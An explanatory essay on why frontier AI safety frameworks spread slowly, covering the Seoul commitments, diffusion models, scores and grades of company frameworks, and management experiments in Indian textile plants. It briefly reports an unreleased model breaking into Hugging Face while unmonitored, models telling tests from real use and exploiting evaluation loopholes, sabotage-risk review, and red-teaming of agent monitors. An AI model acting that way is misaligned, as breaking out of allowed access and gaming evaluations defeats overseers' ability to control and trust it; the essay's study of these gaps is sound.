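# Why leading firms' AI safety practices spread slowly through the industry

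## What it means for a safety practice to spread

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its strongest AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 eleven other companies had published their own, and California had written parts of the format into law. A company can publish a framework without changing how it tests and releases its models.

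Diffusion is the spread of a practice from the firms that started it to others in the industry. Researchers have studied it for decades in factories, quality certification and computer security, and much of what they learned is relevant to AI companies.

A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest level of capability; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A second-tier developer has models that trail the leading ones by months, and it faces less outside scrutiny. Companies in either group can release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. This matters for safety because many safeguards are filters that run on the developer's servers and check what users ask and what the model answers, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

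### What a framework contains

A framework begins with a short list of risk domains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes three on which they are converging: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, such as a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend or that automates AI research. Companies leave most other harms to ordinary risk management. The Forum would reserve frameworks for cases where a model adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines, the path to harm is credible, and the harm would be very large and could arrive too fast to reverse.

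For each domain, the company then sets capability thresholds, which are the abilities a model must have before the company is required to act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes one from Anthropic's 2025 policy, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models and first proposed policies of this kind. Staff test each model against the threshold. A model that does badly on a cursory test may do much better for a determined user, so several companies promise to draw out a model's full capabilities before they judge it.

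Some safeguards protect a model's weights from theft. Others limit what users can do with the model once it is on sale. These include access controls and classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content.

The decision rule connects these parts by requiring the company to have certain safeguards in place before it continues with a model that crosses the threshold. In practice, the company must also judge whether the risk that remains after the safeguards is low enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that model, Astra, can, with suitable tools, discover unknown security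 flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI accordingly required stronger safeguards.

What counts as "low enough" risk is not fully settled. A company can measure risk against a fixed historical standard, or it can measure only how much its own model adds to the risk that rivals' models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the fixed standard could handicap a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that the relative one allows "risk creep", in which each release looks harmless compared with the last.

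Finally, governance covers who decides, who checks, and how the policy changes. Anthropic has an officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

### From one policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's first version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its own framework late that year. The UK government also took up the idea. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine processes for AI companies.

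The larger push came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's announcement lists the leading American companies alongside Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies joined later.

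Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what it had to cover. A company must:

- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds;
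- set out what it will do if a model reaches them and, in the extreme, commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
- assign roles and resources to the work, and report publicly on how it carries it out.

These terms are demanding but leave signatories a good deal of discretion. Signatories should consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. They may withhold commercially sensitive information. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

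The definition of "frontier AI" leaves another gap, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A second-tier developer could sign, publish nothing of substance, and argue with some justification that none of its models qualifies. METR has tried to fill this gap with a draft framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which its *Published company policies* presents as an illustration, not a recommendation.

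### Adoption, implementation and effect

Adoption is a firm's decision to take up a practice, shown by a policy, a certificate or a public commitment. Implementation is how people carry out the practice in their daily work. When a firm has the document but its work does not follow it, scholars of organisations call this decoupling. Effect is whether the practice prevents any harm once people carry it out.

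Firms can adopt a safety practice without yet carrying it out, as happened with outside testing. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers adopted the practice by agreeing to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated that report when firms made the next round of promises.

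What a company does in practice can exceed its written policy as well as fall short of it. In March 2026 METR published an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. The same month, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's policy at the time required outside review only under narrow conditions.

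It is much harder to know whether any of this testing averted a harm, because a disaster that did not happen leaves no record of what prevented it. Testing can also fail even when everyone does their job. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

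Most gaps between document and practice are less dramatic than a refusal of access. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that, in its first year under the policy, it finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. A company can close such gaps by changing its practice or changing the rule, and Anthropic did some of each. It began to track the missing techniques systematically and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

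OpenAI had a more serious case in 2026, when an unreleased model it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had existed since December 2023, but monitoring was not running on the model because, according to the chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, and this monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing.

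California's legislators drew the same distinction in Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law lets companies design their own practices and lets public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach in detail.

### A model of how fast adoption spreads

Most mathematical work on diffusion starts from an equation that Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the model and its many descendants. Let F(t) be the share of potential adopters that have adopted by time t. Those that have not yet adopted do so at the rate p + qF(t). Here p is outside push, anything that would move a company even if no rival had moved: a summit, a regulator, its own founders' convictions. The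 other parameter, q, is imitation, and its pull grows with the share of companies that have already adopted. If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

In past applications, mostly to consumer goods, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. After five years, (p+q)t is 2.05 and e^(−2.05) is about 0.129. The numerator is then 0.871 and the denominator 2.63, which gives 33% adoption. The other rows use the same calculation with weaker imitation or a weaker outside push.

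| | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average values (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | 33% | 81% | 97% |
| Weak imitation (p = 0.03, q = 0.10) | 17% | 38% | 58% |
| Weak outside push (p = 0.005, q = 0.38) | 7% | 37% | 81% |

A weak outside push slows adoption most in the early years, when there are few adopters to imitate. The comparison is slightly uneven, because p falls to a sixth of its average value and q only to about a quarter. By the tenth year, adoption is level in the two slow cases, and after that strong imitation raises adoption in the third row well above the second. The early years matter most for a practice that has to be in place within a few years.

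Both outside pressure and imitation occur among AI companies. The two-day Seoul summit was an example of outside pressure. As for imitation, Williams and Freund note that companies modelled many of their safety policies on Anthropic's. Anthropic also commits in its own policy to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

The numbers in the table are an illustration, not a forecast. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications and related the parameters to the kind of innovation and the country, so there is no reason to expect a safety policy to share the average for household goods. With only a few dozen developers, one company's decision also moves the total by several percentage points, so the smooth curve is a rough guide at best. An S-shaped curve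 can also appear without any imitation, because companies differ in how ready they are to adopt.

Two omissions matter more here. The first is quality. F counts each company as either in or out, so Cohere, whose framework covers malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, adds as much to the total as a company with detailed thresholds for biological weapons. F tracks only adoption, and it could reach 100% without any company implementing its framework.

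The second is abandonment. Bass's equation assumes that adopters never stop. Langrené and colleagues describe a later variant that subtracts μF, where μ is the rate at which adopters drop out. If a tenth of adopters dropped out each year and p and q had their average values, adoption would level off at about 76%, ignoring chance fluctuations.

Even that variant would miss the change Anthropic made in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. The company argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports, so it still counts as an adopter, although the policy's central commitment has changed. Williams and Freund came to see the change as better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured, but they worry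 that others will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

### Four obstacles

The parameters p and q set the speed of diffusion but do not explain why a particular firm has not adopted a practice. In *What Do Managers Do?*, Gibbons and Henderson (2012) examined that question for management practices, after decades of evidence that similar firms in the same industry differ widely and persistently in productivity. They sort the explanations into four categories.

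- **Perception:** managers do not know that their firm is behind.
- **Inspiration:** they know it is behind, but not what would fix it.
- **Motivation:** they know what would fix it, but have too little incentive to do it.
- **Implementation:** they know what to do and are trying hard, and still cannot get the organisation to do it.

Gibbons and Henderson focused mainly on implementation, which they trace to relational contracts, the unwritten understandings on which much good practice depends. But they were writing about practices that make the firm itself more productive. Much of the benefit of an AI safety practice goes to people outside the company, so motivation matters more than it does in a factory. The rest of this account covers these four obstacles, then what customers and the law can do about them.

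## How far frontier safety practices have spread

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve of them have published a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

Six signatories have published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

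Sources disagree on whether Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has a sheet on the Seoul commitments that lists the company as having published a framework it is still implementing. But the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, lists Z.ai as not having one, which agrees with METR's list. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, have neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

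Safety frameworks have spread quickly for a practice that supposedly spreads slowly. In August 2024, METR compared three frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When METR (2025) repeated the exercise in March 2025, twelve existed. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish theirs by the French summit a month earlier. The number of companies with a framework rose from one to twelve in eighteen months. With average values for consumer goods, Bass's equation gives about 6% adoption after that time, compared with 60% among the Seoul signatories.

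That comparison makes the industry look better than it should, because these companies had already promised to publish. Later adoption also fits the equation badly. It should have kept climbing as companies had more examples to imitate, but the count has stayed at twelve. The summit deadline seems to have been a strong outside push that ended with the summit.

Companies that already had a framework have kept revising it. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published fuller versions as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached. Frameworks spread quickly from company to company, and then new adoption stopped. The evidence on whether their content spread is much less favourable.

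### Scoring the twelve documents

In March 2026 a team of researchers published scores for all twelve frameworks. They started from risk-management standards in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and turned these into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company lists known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
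- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and how it turns that limit into thresholds for its models and its safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the public learns.

The researchers scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency across companies.

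Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median score was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any dimension.

The companies' results are low partly because the criteria are, as the researchers describe them, aspirational. AI companies have had about three years to develop such practices, while the nuclear power industry had decades. The differences between companies are more useful than the overall level for studying how practices spread, since all twelve were assessed against the same criteria.

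Some content did spread. Most of the companies monitor two to four risk domains from much the same short list, and most have reasonably clear rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model. METR noted that NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, focusing more on risks in particular areas of use than on catastrophes.

The documents have similar headings but very different contents. How often companies promise to test their models is a good example, because such a commitment takes one sentence to write and any competitor can read it. Anthropic's policy scored 100% for specifying the interval in both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Naver, near the bottom overall, scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Scores for protecting staff who report violations were similarly uneven, with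 Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and xAI scoring high and the other eight scoring little or nothing.

Even when two companies define a term, their definitions can differ greatly. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Many other companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a significant increase in what an attacker could do) without specifying how much would count.

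### The peer ceiling

An outside observer could object that the criteria ask for things no AI company can yet do. The researchers' answer was to calculate a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every single criterion. Suppose there are three firms and three criteria of equal weight:

| | Capability thresholds | Safeguards | Outside audit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
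| Firm A | 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Firm B | 20% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Firm C | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| Best on each criterion | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Each of the three firms averages 30%. A firm that adopted A's thresholds, B's safeguards and C's audits would score 60% without developing any new practices.

For the real frameworks the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. (The researchers' conclusion has 51%, which follows from a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis. But 28% is simply OpenAI's total in that dimension. Taking the best score criterion by criterion, as the definition requires, gives 39% there and 54% overall.)

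A company with the median score that copied Anthropic's whole document would raise its score from 18% to 34%. To gain another 20 points, it would have to borrow from several companies, including some with poor overall scores. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers count as capability leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

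No firm is exemplary in every area. Amazon has the best account of how it would protect a model from theft, which runs to nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. Only G42 has a proper management committee for AI risk, and it also promises yearly external audits. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. Cohere comes last overall but has the clearest method for ranking harms by likelihood and severity. Firms that copied only the leader would therefore miss some good practices, and the leader itself could learn from the others.

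The ceiling is biased upward because it takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so overly generous scores affect it more than overly harsh ones do. If every company deserved 25% on some criterion and the scorers gave one of them 50% by mistake, the ceiling for that criterion would be 50%. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than 36 points, but it would take many such mistakes to eliminate it.

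### Adoption problems and innovation problems

A company may score low because it has not adopted something its competitors already do, which the researchers call an adoption problem, or because nobody has worked out how to do it, which they call an innovation problem. The peer ceiling roughly separates the two. Companies could close the gap between the median and the ceiling by copying one another, but the remaining gap to 100% consists of measures that no company's document yet contains.

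| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Median to ceiling | Ceiling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points | 61 points |

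The failure to adopt known practices is clearest in governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, and at least one AI company has a fairly good written version of most of these arrangements. Yet the median scores for having an executive risk officer and a management risk committee are both zero. Only OpenAI and Naver describe a board committee with real oversight of AI risk.

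Microsoft (24%) and Amazon (22%) have long-established boards and auditors but score far below Anthropic, and Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (11%) are below the median. Inexperience with corporate governance therefore does not explain the low scores very well. The researchers suggest three other explanations, which the scores cannot distinguish: frontier AI may need different governance practices, companies may not have carried their existing practices over into their frameworks, or they may lack the incentive or capacity to be specific.

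Risk analysis looks more like an innovation problem, because firms can't easily copy numerical limits that nobody has published, especially if nobody knows how to calculate them. No company combines the severity of a harm with a probability to state how much risk it will accept. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Nor has any company committed to a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a limit on how often attempts to bypass them may succeed.

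The contrast also appears within risk treatment. The highest score is 74% for security measures but 40% for safeguards against misuse. Security teams can draw on decades of work on protecting computers, far more than is available to people designing safeguards for AI models. Measures against loss of control, where a model itself pursues harmful aims, score lowest, with a median of 6% and a high of 30%. How to make these measures work is still an open research question.

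Still, the two problems are harder to separate than the table suggests. Even in risk analysis, copying would more than double the median score. A low top score can also hide practices that already exist outside the frameworks. No company scores above 10% on searching for unknown kinds of risk, which by this test would make it an innovation problem. But a method was already available. In 2022 Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack their own system to find flaws without looking for a particular one. OpenAI's first framework, the 2023 beta, even promised a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, but OpenAI later dropped it from the document.

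Some gaps can be closed without new science. None of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Because all of them score zero on that criterion, the ceiling is also zero, and the calculation counts the gap as one of innovation, even though a company could close it with a contract clause.

### What the scores leave out

The researchers scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company could score higher than its practices deserve. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the report in which a developer normally gives such results. A company that tests carefully but writes little would score lower than it deserves. The researchers think a low score still matters in that case, because outsiders have only the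 document to go by.

The criteria also give more credit for making a commitment than for its quality. A company can earn credit for setting a capability threshold too high to flag any model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

Such points may be easiest to earn for companies away from the frontier. A firm whose models are unlikely to cross a threshold soon risks little by making an ambitious promise about what it will do if they do. This may explain why smaller developers score well on particular criteria, and if so, the peer ceiling is harder to reach than it looks. G42's third place also calls for caution, because the organisation that produced the scores had helped G42 write its framework.

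Scoring also depends on judgement, and the weights show roughly how much one judgement can change a company's total. Board oversight counts for 2.5% of the total (half of a fifth of a quarter), so moving a company from 25% to 50% on that criterion adds about 0.6 points to its overall score. Two increases of that size would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, while Cohere would need about sixteen to reach the median. The order of closely ranked companies therefore means little, but the gap between the top two and the bottom three is fairly reliable.

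The scores also reflect the policies at one point in time. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and do not cover the February 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and some of their commitments became vaguer.

### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, uses evidence up to 3 June. Staff gathered public material on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave grades from A to F against absolute standards, weighting the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. A company's overall grade is the average across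 the domains.

The last column of the table matters most here because it shows the panel's grades for the testing companies had carried out, regardless of what they had promised in their policies. The grades cover tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, access for outside testers before release, and rewards for people who find flaws.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
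|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, only Meta improved. Four received lower grades and three stayed the same. If good practice were spreading from the leaders, the companies below them should be catching up, but only Meta was.

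However, the fall in overall grades is weaker evidence than it looks. The Institute added two indicators in this edition, on safety incidents and military use, and either could lower a company's grade without any change in how it tests its models. The overall grade also includes things not usually considered safety practices, such as whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The grades for individual domains are more useful for tracking how safety practices spread.

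The panel and the researchers ranked the frameworks of the five companies they both assessed in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swapped places. The researchers scored Meta slightly higher because it had published concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's wording left more to the company's discretion. The Institute took its framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from the group that produced the percentage scores, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. However, the panel did its own grading and had newer versions of some of the documents.

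Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for frameworks they have not published. The Institute explains that their ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation.

The risk assessment grades drop sharply after the first three companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+, Meta has a D+ and xAI a D-, and the four companies without a framework all fail. Companies that publish frameworks therefore tend to test more, at least as far as outsiders can see, but the frameworks may not be the cause. A company that already employs people to test for dangerous capabilities will find it easier to write a policy about testing. The grading panel also works mostly from public evidence, so a company that tests without telling anyone will look like one that does not test.

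xAI shows how little a company's own account can settle. The Future of Life Institute sheet on the Seoul commitments lists its framework as "substantially implemented", on the strength of the company's survey response. In the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

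## Firms that do not see the gap or do not know what to copy

Companies in much older industries also misjudge their own practices, as economists have found by comparing managers' opinions with independent scores. The World Management Survey, which economists began in the early 2000s, measures how well managers run factories, shops, hospitals and schools. For factories, interviewers talk to a plant manager by phone for about 45 minutes and score 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). These cover how the firm monitors its work, sets targets, and rewards and promotes its staff.

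*The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014) explains how the interviewers guard against flattering answers. They ask open questions, such as how the manager monitors production, and press for examples until they can settle on a score. Managers do not know they are being scored, and interviewers do not know how well the firm performs. When a second person listened in and scored the same call, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89.

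Firms with higher scores tend to be more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. At the end of the call, the interviewer also asks managers to rate their firm's management from 1 to 10, excluding themselves. These ratings are unrelated to productivity, and many managers underrate well-run firms or overrate badly run ones. Managers who think their badly run factory is above average have little reason to look for better methods.

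### The Indian textile experiment

In *Does Management Matter?* (2011), the economists Bloom, Eifert and colleagues describe an experiment on cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, run between 2008 and 2010 to find out what happens when someone points out the gap. A large international consultancy telephoned 66 firms and offered them free advice, but only 17 accepted. Most of those that refused said they did not need help with management, or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time. The firms most confident that they had nothing to learn may therefore never have entered the experiment, although the 17 had similar assets and management scores to the rest.

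The 17 firms ran 28 plants, employed about 270 people each and had been in business for 20 years on average. The consultants chose 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, and recorded whether each plant used each one. The practices included maintaining machines regularly, recording defects by type, sorting and labelling yarn, and writing job descriptions. At the start, the plants used about a quarter of the practices, and the best plant used just over half. Most plants already recorded defects in their cloth, but hardly any used the records to prevent new ones.

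The researchers had enough staff to follow 20 plants closely. Consultants spent a month assessing each of these plants and gave its managers detailed recommendations. At 14 of them, chosen at random, the consultants stayed for four more months to help put the recommendations into practice, for example by attending the first few weeks of daily production meetings and advising managers on how to run them. The other six served as controls. Another eight plants belonged to the same firms but had no consultants of their own.

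Adoption rose by 38 percentage points in the plants that had help and by 12 points in those that had only the diagnosis. It did not change on average between 2008 and 2011 in more than 100 other plants in the area, which had neither. Knowing about the gap and having a list of remedies made some difference, but only about a third as much as when plants also had four months of help. The 12 points may overstate the effect of the diagnosis, because the consultants gave the control plants a little further advice in return for their data.

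The new practices quickly made the treated firms more productive and profitable. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report that output in these firms rose by 9.4% relative to the controls. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour, capital and other inputs a plant uses, rose by 16.6%. They estimate that yearly profits roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000 per plant. In the published version of the original study, Bloom and colleagues also report that the treated firms opened more plants within three years.

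The profit figure is the least certain of these. The firms would not show the researchers their accounts, so the researchers estimated it from savings on defects, stocks and labour. The consultants collected the data on their own results, so a member of the research team visited about every other month to check the data. With only 20 plants, chance could affect the exact figures, but output and quality improved in every treated plant.

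### Why the firms had not adopted the practices before

Adopting the practices cost less than $3,000 per firm, not counting the consultants' time, and several of the firms were already spending far more on new machines. To find out what else had prevented adoption, the consultants went through a fixed series of questions every two months about the practices each firm still lacked: whether anything outside the firm prevented the practice, whether the managers had heard of it, whether they could adopt it with their present staff and equipment, and whether the owner thought it would be profitable.

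At the start, about 15% of the practices on the list were missing because nobody at the plant had heard of them. These were mostly newer ideas, such as regular review meetings and written procedures on the factory wall. Slightly over 45% were missing because managers who knew of them wrongly believed they would be unprofitable. The plants used only about a quarter of the list, so these two reasons explain roughly four-fifths of the missing practices.

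Many textile mill owners saw no need to record defects because their cloth was as good as their neighbours'. They were often right, but quality across the whole local industry was poor by international standards, so comparing themselves with one another could not reveal the gap. Others had heard of preventive maintenance but preferred to run their looms until they broke.

The consultants quickly dispelled ignorance but took longer to change mistaken beliefs. They typically persuaded a plant to try maintenance on a few machines, then extended the practice once the trial had worked. Part of the four months of help therefore went into convincing people, so the extra 26 points of adoption in the treated plants reflect persuasion as well as the difficulty of organising a change that everyone already wants.

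Better-run competitors had not driven these firms out of business either. A 50% tariff kept out much foreign cloth, and owners trusted only relatives with senior jobs, which limited how much a well-run firm could grow. The number of brothers and sons in the owning family predicted a firm's size better than its management score did.

### What lasted and what spread

The economists returned in 2017 and found all 17 firms willing to take part again, although one was closing down after its owner's death. The table gives the average share of the 38 practices in use.

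| | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with diagnosis and help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Other plants of the firms that had help | about 30% | 47% | 47% |

Bloom and colleagues say the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Their net loss was smaller, at 40% of their gain (14 of 35 points), because they had also added a few practices. The control plants lost two-thirds of a much smaller gain. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, and the researchers estimate that workers in the treated firms were still about 35% more productive.

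Plants often dropped practices when a new manager arrived or when the firm's directors had less time for the factory. Displays of written procedures were among the first practices they dropped. No plant stopped recording defects by type, clearing old stock or maintaining machines preventively once it had begun. These practices were closely tied to the improvements that managers saw first.

Practices spread well within the treated firms but almost never between firms. Owners copied them into their other plants, which by 2017 had caught up with the ones the consultants had helped. The control firms picked up a few ideas from elsewhere in the industry, but the researchers found none that said it had learned from a treated firm. Even a cheap, profitable practice could fail to spread to a nearby factory.

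American data seem at first to contradict this. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) used a compulsory survey, run with the US Census Bureau in 2010 and 2015, that asked about 35,000 factories 16 questions on monitoring, targets and incentives. After correction for measurement error, about 40% of the variation in scores was between plants of the same firm. If practices spread so easily within a firm, its plants should have more similar scores.

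The two findings differ mostly because the studies covered different kinds of firm. In American firms with two plants, less than 10% of the variation in practices was between the plants. In firms with 150 or more, it was about 65%. Large firms work in many industries and places, and allowing for that cut the average share of variation within firms from 42% to 19%. The Indian firms typically had two plants, which all wove cotton in the same region and were closely managed by one family. Both studies are therefore consistent with practices spreading easily within a small, closely managed firm, while a large firm can be nearly as varied as a whole industry. A safety practice used by one AI team at Amazon or Samsung may not reach the company's other AI teams.

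Researchers also used the American survey to compare counties that had won a large new plant, often from a multinational, with counties that had narrowly lost it. In the winning counties, management scores at existing factories rose in industries that often exchange managers with the new plant's industry. The effect in other industries was about zero. Managers who change jobs probably carry the practices with them, although managers in related industries may also meet more often and learn from each other that way. An AI company may likewise gain more from hiring people who have done safety work at a leading developer than from reading that developer's policy.

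### Preventive innovations

Indian mill owners could at least see the new practices working. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who wrote the standard textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, argued that some innovations spread slowly because their benefits are hard to see. He called these preventive innovations, which people adopt now to lower the chance of something bad later, such as wearing a seat belt or getting vaccinated. They take money or effort right away, but the benefit is that something bad doesn't happen, and it might not have happened anyway.

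An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to tell from accident records whether an AI safety practice works. Suppose a practice halves a company's yearly chance of a grave accident, from 2% to 1%. Twelve companies would have a 55% chance of getting through five years without such an accident if they all adopted it, and a 30% chance if none did. Five years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the practice works. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 2,300 company-years of records with the practice and as many without it.

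In the Indian plants, defects began to fall about five weeks after the consultants started. Preventive maintenance is also a preventive innovation, and the owners were sceptical of it for much the reason Rogers gave. But looms break down so often that a trial on a few machines could show whether maintenance worked. People resist a preventive practice most when the event it prevents is rare as well as invisible.

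The results of some AI safeguards are easier to measure than those of others. A developer whose users try to get past its filters can count how many attempts succeed before and after a change. It cannot do the same for a rule about when to stop training a model that might one day help someone build a biological weapon. If Rogers was right that practices spread faster when their results are visible, filters should spread faster than stopping rules, even among companies that take both risks seriously.

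### What outsiders can learn from the leading AI companies

An AI company can find out much more about its rivals than an Indian mill owner could. The frameworks and their scores are public, as are test results for many models, so a developer can learn in an afternoon whether its policy is behind. But a public grade is a less thorough diagnosis than the Indian plants received, because nobody spends a month at the company examining how it works.

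A company can also misjudge its model rather than its policy. OpenAI had a safety framework and still underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. A second-tier developer that tests less is more likely to make that mistake, and reading a rival's framework will not correct it.

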